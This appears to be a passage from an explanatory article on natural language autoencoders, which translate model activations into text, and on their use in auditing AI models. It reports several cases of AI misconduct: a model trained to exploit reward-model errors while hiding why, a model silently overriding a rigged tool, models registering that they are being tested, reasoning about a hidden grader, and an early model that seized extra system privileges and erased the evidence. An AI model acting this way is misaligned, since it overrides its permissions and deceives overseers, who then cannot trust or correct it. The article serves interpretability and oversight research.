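The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

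Minimising reconstruction error does not by itself favour readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both the verbaliser and the reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model is "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from this style. The explanations inherit some of their form, and possibly some biases, from another model's guesses.

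The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and full training brought the NLAs for three Claude models to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### What NLAs found in audits

Some explanations led to discoveries that researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA explanations kept referring to a Russian-speaking user long before the model wrote any Russian, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

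In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the question.

Editing an explanation can test whether it is connected to behaviour. In one example, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the previous line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then wrote "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Replacing the whole activation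 with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that a model represents that it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so. For each transcript, Anthropic read the explanations at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript if any of them referred to an evaluation. The paper reports such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, in which the model never voiced any suspicion, 26% of those from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the percentage.

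These comparisons show that the explanations reflect some difference between tests and ordinary use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that the comparisons don't show that this difference is a belief about being tested. An internal state that registered artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing conditions, because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary.

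The hardest test was an auditing game in which an AI agent had to discover what a model's odd behaviours had in common. The researchers had trained the model, a version of Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It had read invented documents about 52 such errors, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, and had learned to act on 47 of them and conceal the reason. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

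This is a large relative improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented documents, and some of what it wrote could have come from those traces instead of the activation. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it found the answer almost immediately and the NLA gave no benefit.

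### What a good reconstruction proves

If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a text, the text contains information about that activation, but it may still be false. In the example network, the input (1, 1, 1) gives the hidden activations (2, 1), and (0.2, 0.3, 1) gives (0.5, 0). Suppose a verbaliser writes "x1 and x2 are both low" for the first and "x1 and x2 are both high" for the second. A reconstructor trained alongside it can learn to return (2, 1) for "low" and (0.5, 0) for "high", with zero error, although both sentences are false. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that reconstruction requires a text to identify an activation, but not to describe what the activation does.

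A description can also be true without explaining anything. Hidden states almost always identify the text that produced them, so a description can score well by quoting that text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained one NLA to read activations from twelve consecutive positions at once. The longest passage its explanations copied from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens of the text, without an explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this NLA.

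The share that the reconstruction misses may matter more than its size suggests. Suppose an activation has two independent parts with variances of 9 and 1, and the model's answer depends only on the smaller part. A text that conveys the larger part perfectly and omits the smaller one gets an FVE of 0.9 but leaves out everything that affects the answer. Two activations that get the same text also get the same reconstruction, so the text can't explain any difference in how the model uses them. A standard NLA also reads only one layer, and Bazzani and Mossing found that some information was easier to recover from earlier layers.

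More training can make explanations less useful while the reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on several tasks. Every score rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing when a passage had been written and which technique the model might have used on a maths problem, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaced details useful to an auditor with details that reduced the reconstruction error more.

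### Tests for private codes and false claims

A verbaliser and a reconstructor trained together could develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that its plain meaning doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and this drop didn't grow during training. Summarising them in two or three sentences lowered it much more, but a summary also leaves out some of the plain meaning.

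These results are good evidence against a code hidden in word order or unusual phrasing. They can't rule out a code made of false statements, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the falsehood. "Neither x1 nor x2 is large" paraphrases the false sentence in the example, and a reconstructor may treat both alike.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested the content of the explanations by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. In a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, it got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The explanations still scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score seems to depend on the gist of the text, because paraphrasing preserved it and masking the content words destroyed it. The 2% is a lower bound, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the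 activations only 28% of the time.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose facts were known exactly. All five standard runs developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbaliser, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims still affected the reconstruction. This swap tests for a private code more directly than paraphrasing does, because the new reconstructor has had no chance to learn the code. The experiments show that such codes can arise, but not how common they are in NLAs for large models.

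Large NLAs produce explanations with made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanation included a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were true more often than claims about specifics, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

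Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a reward from a judge, another language model that compared each explanation with the text. Applying this reward throughout training made the explanations vague, so they used it only for a final 50 steps. The judge ignored claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's internal state, so the reward doesn't directly improve the claims that auditors most need to verify.

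Dingeto's own remedy is instead to train the target model further, so that a simple linear probe can still read chosen facts from it. The probe can then check what the verbaliser writes about those facts. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, a true claim scored higher than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. But someone must choose the facts in advance, and a verbaliser trained on the altered model still stated them correctly less than half the time.

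### Can models report their own states?

When a model explains itself, it may only be inferring a plausible reason from the conversation, as any reader could. To distinguish inference from introspection, researchers need to change something inside the model that doesn't appear in the text. In 2025, Jack Lindsey added a direction representing a concept to a model's activations and tested whether the model could report the concept. According to a summary by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, models sometimes could, and Anthropic described the result as evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states.

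The experiment shows that a report can depend on an internal state, but not that everyday explanations do, and some information seems inaccessible to ordinary self-report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of blog authors, the period of prose excerpts and the native language of essay writers. With almost all of 32 ways of asking, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. Its activations evidently contained clues that it didn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the same tasks would reveal less hidden knowledge in a stronger model.

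Work from 2026 suggests that models can put only part of their processing into words. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* describes how Anthropic's Jacobian lens method found a small "workspace" of concepts that models can verbalise. Models use these concepts for multi-step reasoning, while other processing is more automatic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn of a related problem with NLAs, which is that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to name it, even though mathematical analysis of its activations can detect it.

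Explaining why a model gave an answer may be harder still. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. Removing the misleading square eliminated some of its wrong answers but not others. A judge tried to tell the two kinds apart from an NLA explanation of the activation at the last square. The judge's performance stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the NLA helped much.

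They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. This may be because an activation records what happened on one input, while the prediction is about a different input. Running the model on the changed prompt shows directly whether its behaviour changes.

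### Use at the end of 2026

Developers now commonly use NLAs to audit models before release. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, NLAs helped researchers find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. NLA explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

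An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which limits how much of a transcript people can examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position in texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing therefore tried averaging the activations over several positions. Averaging helped reveal invented information that spanned many tokens, but it hid a secret word that showed up mainly at one position.

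Anthropic's researchers treat the explanations as a source of hypotheses. Anthropic advises reading them for recurring themes and confirming findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. Lindsey argues that the decline in monitorability makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. But many monitoring techniques are new, and AISI warned in December 2026 that researchers still poorly understand how well these techniques work and what their limits are.
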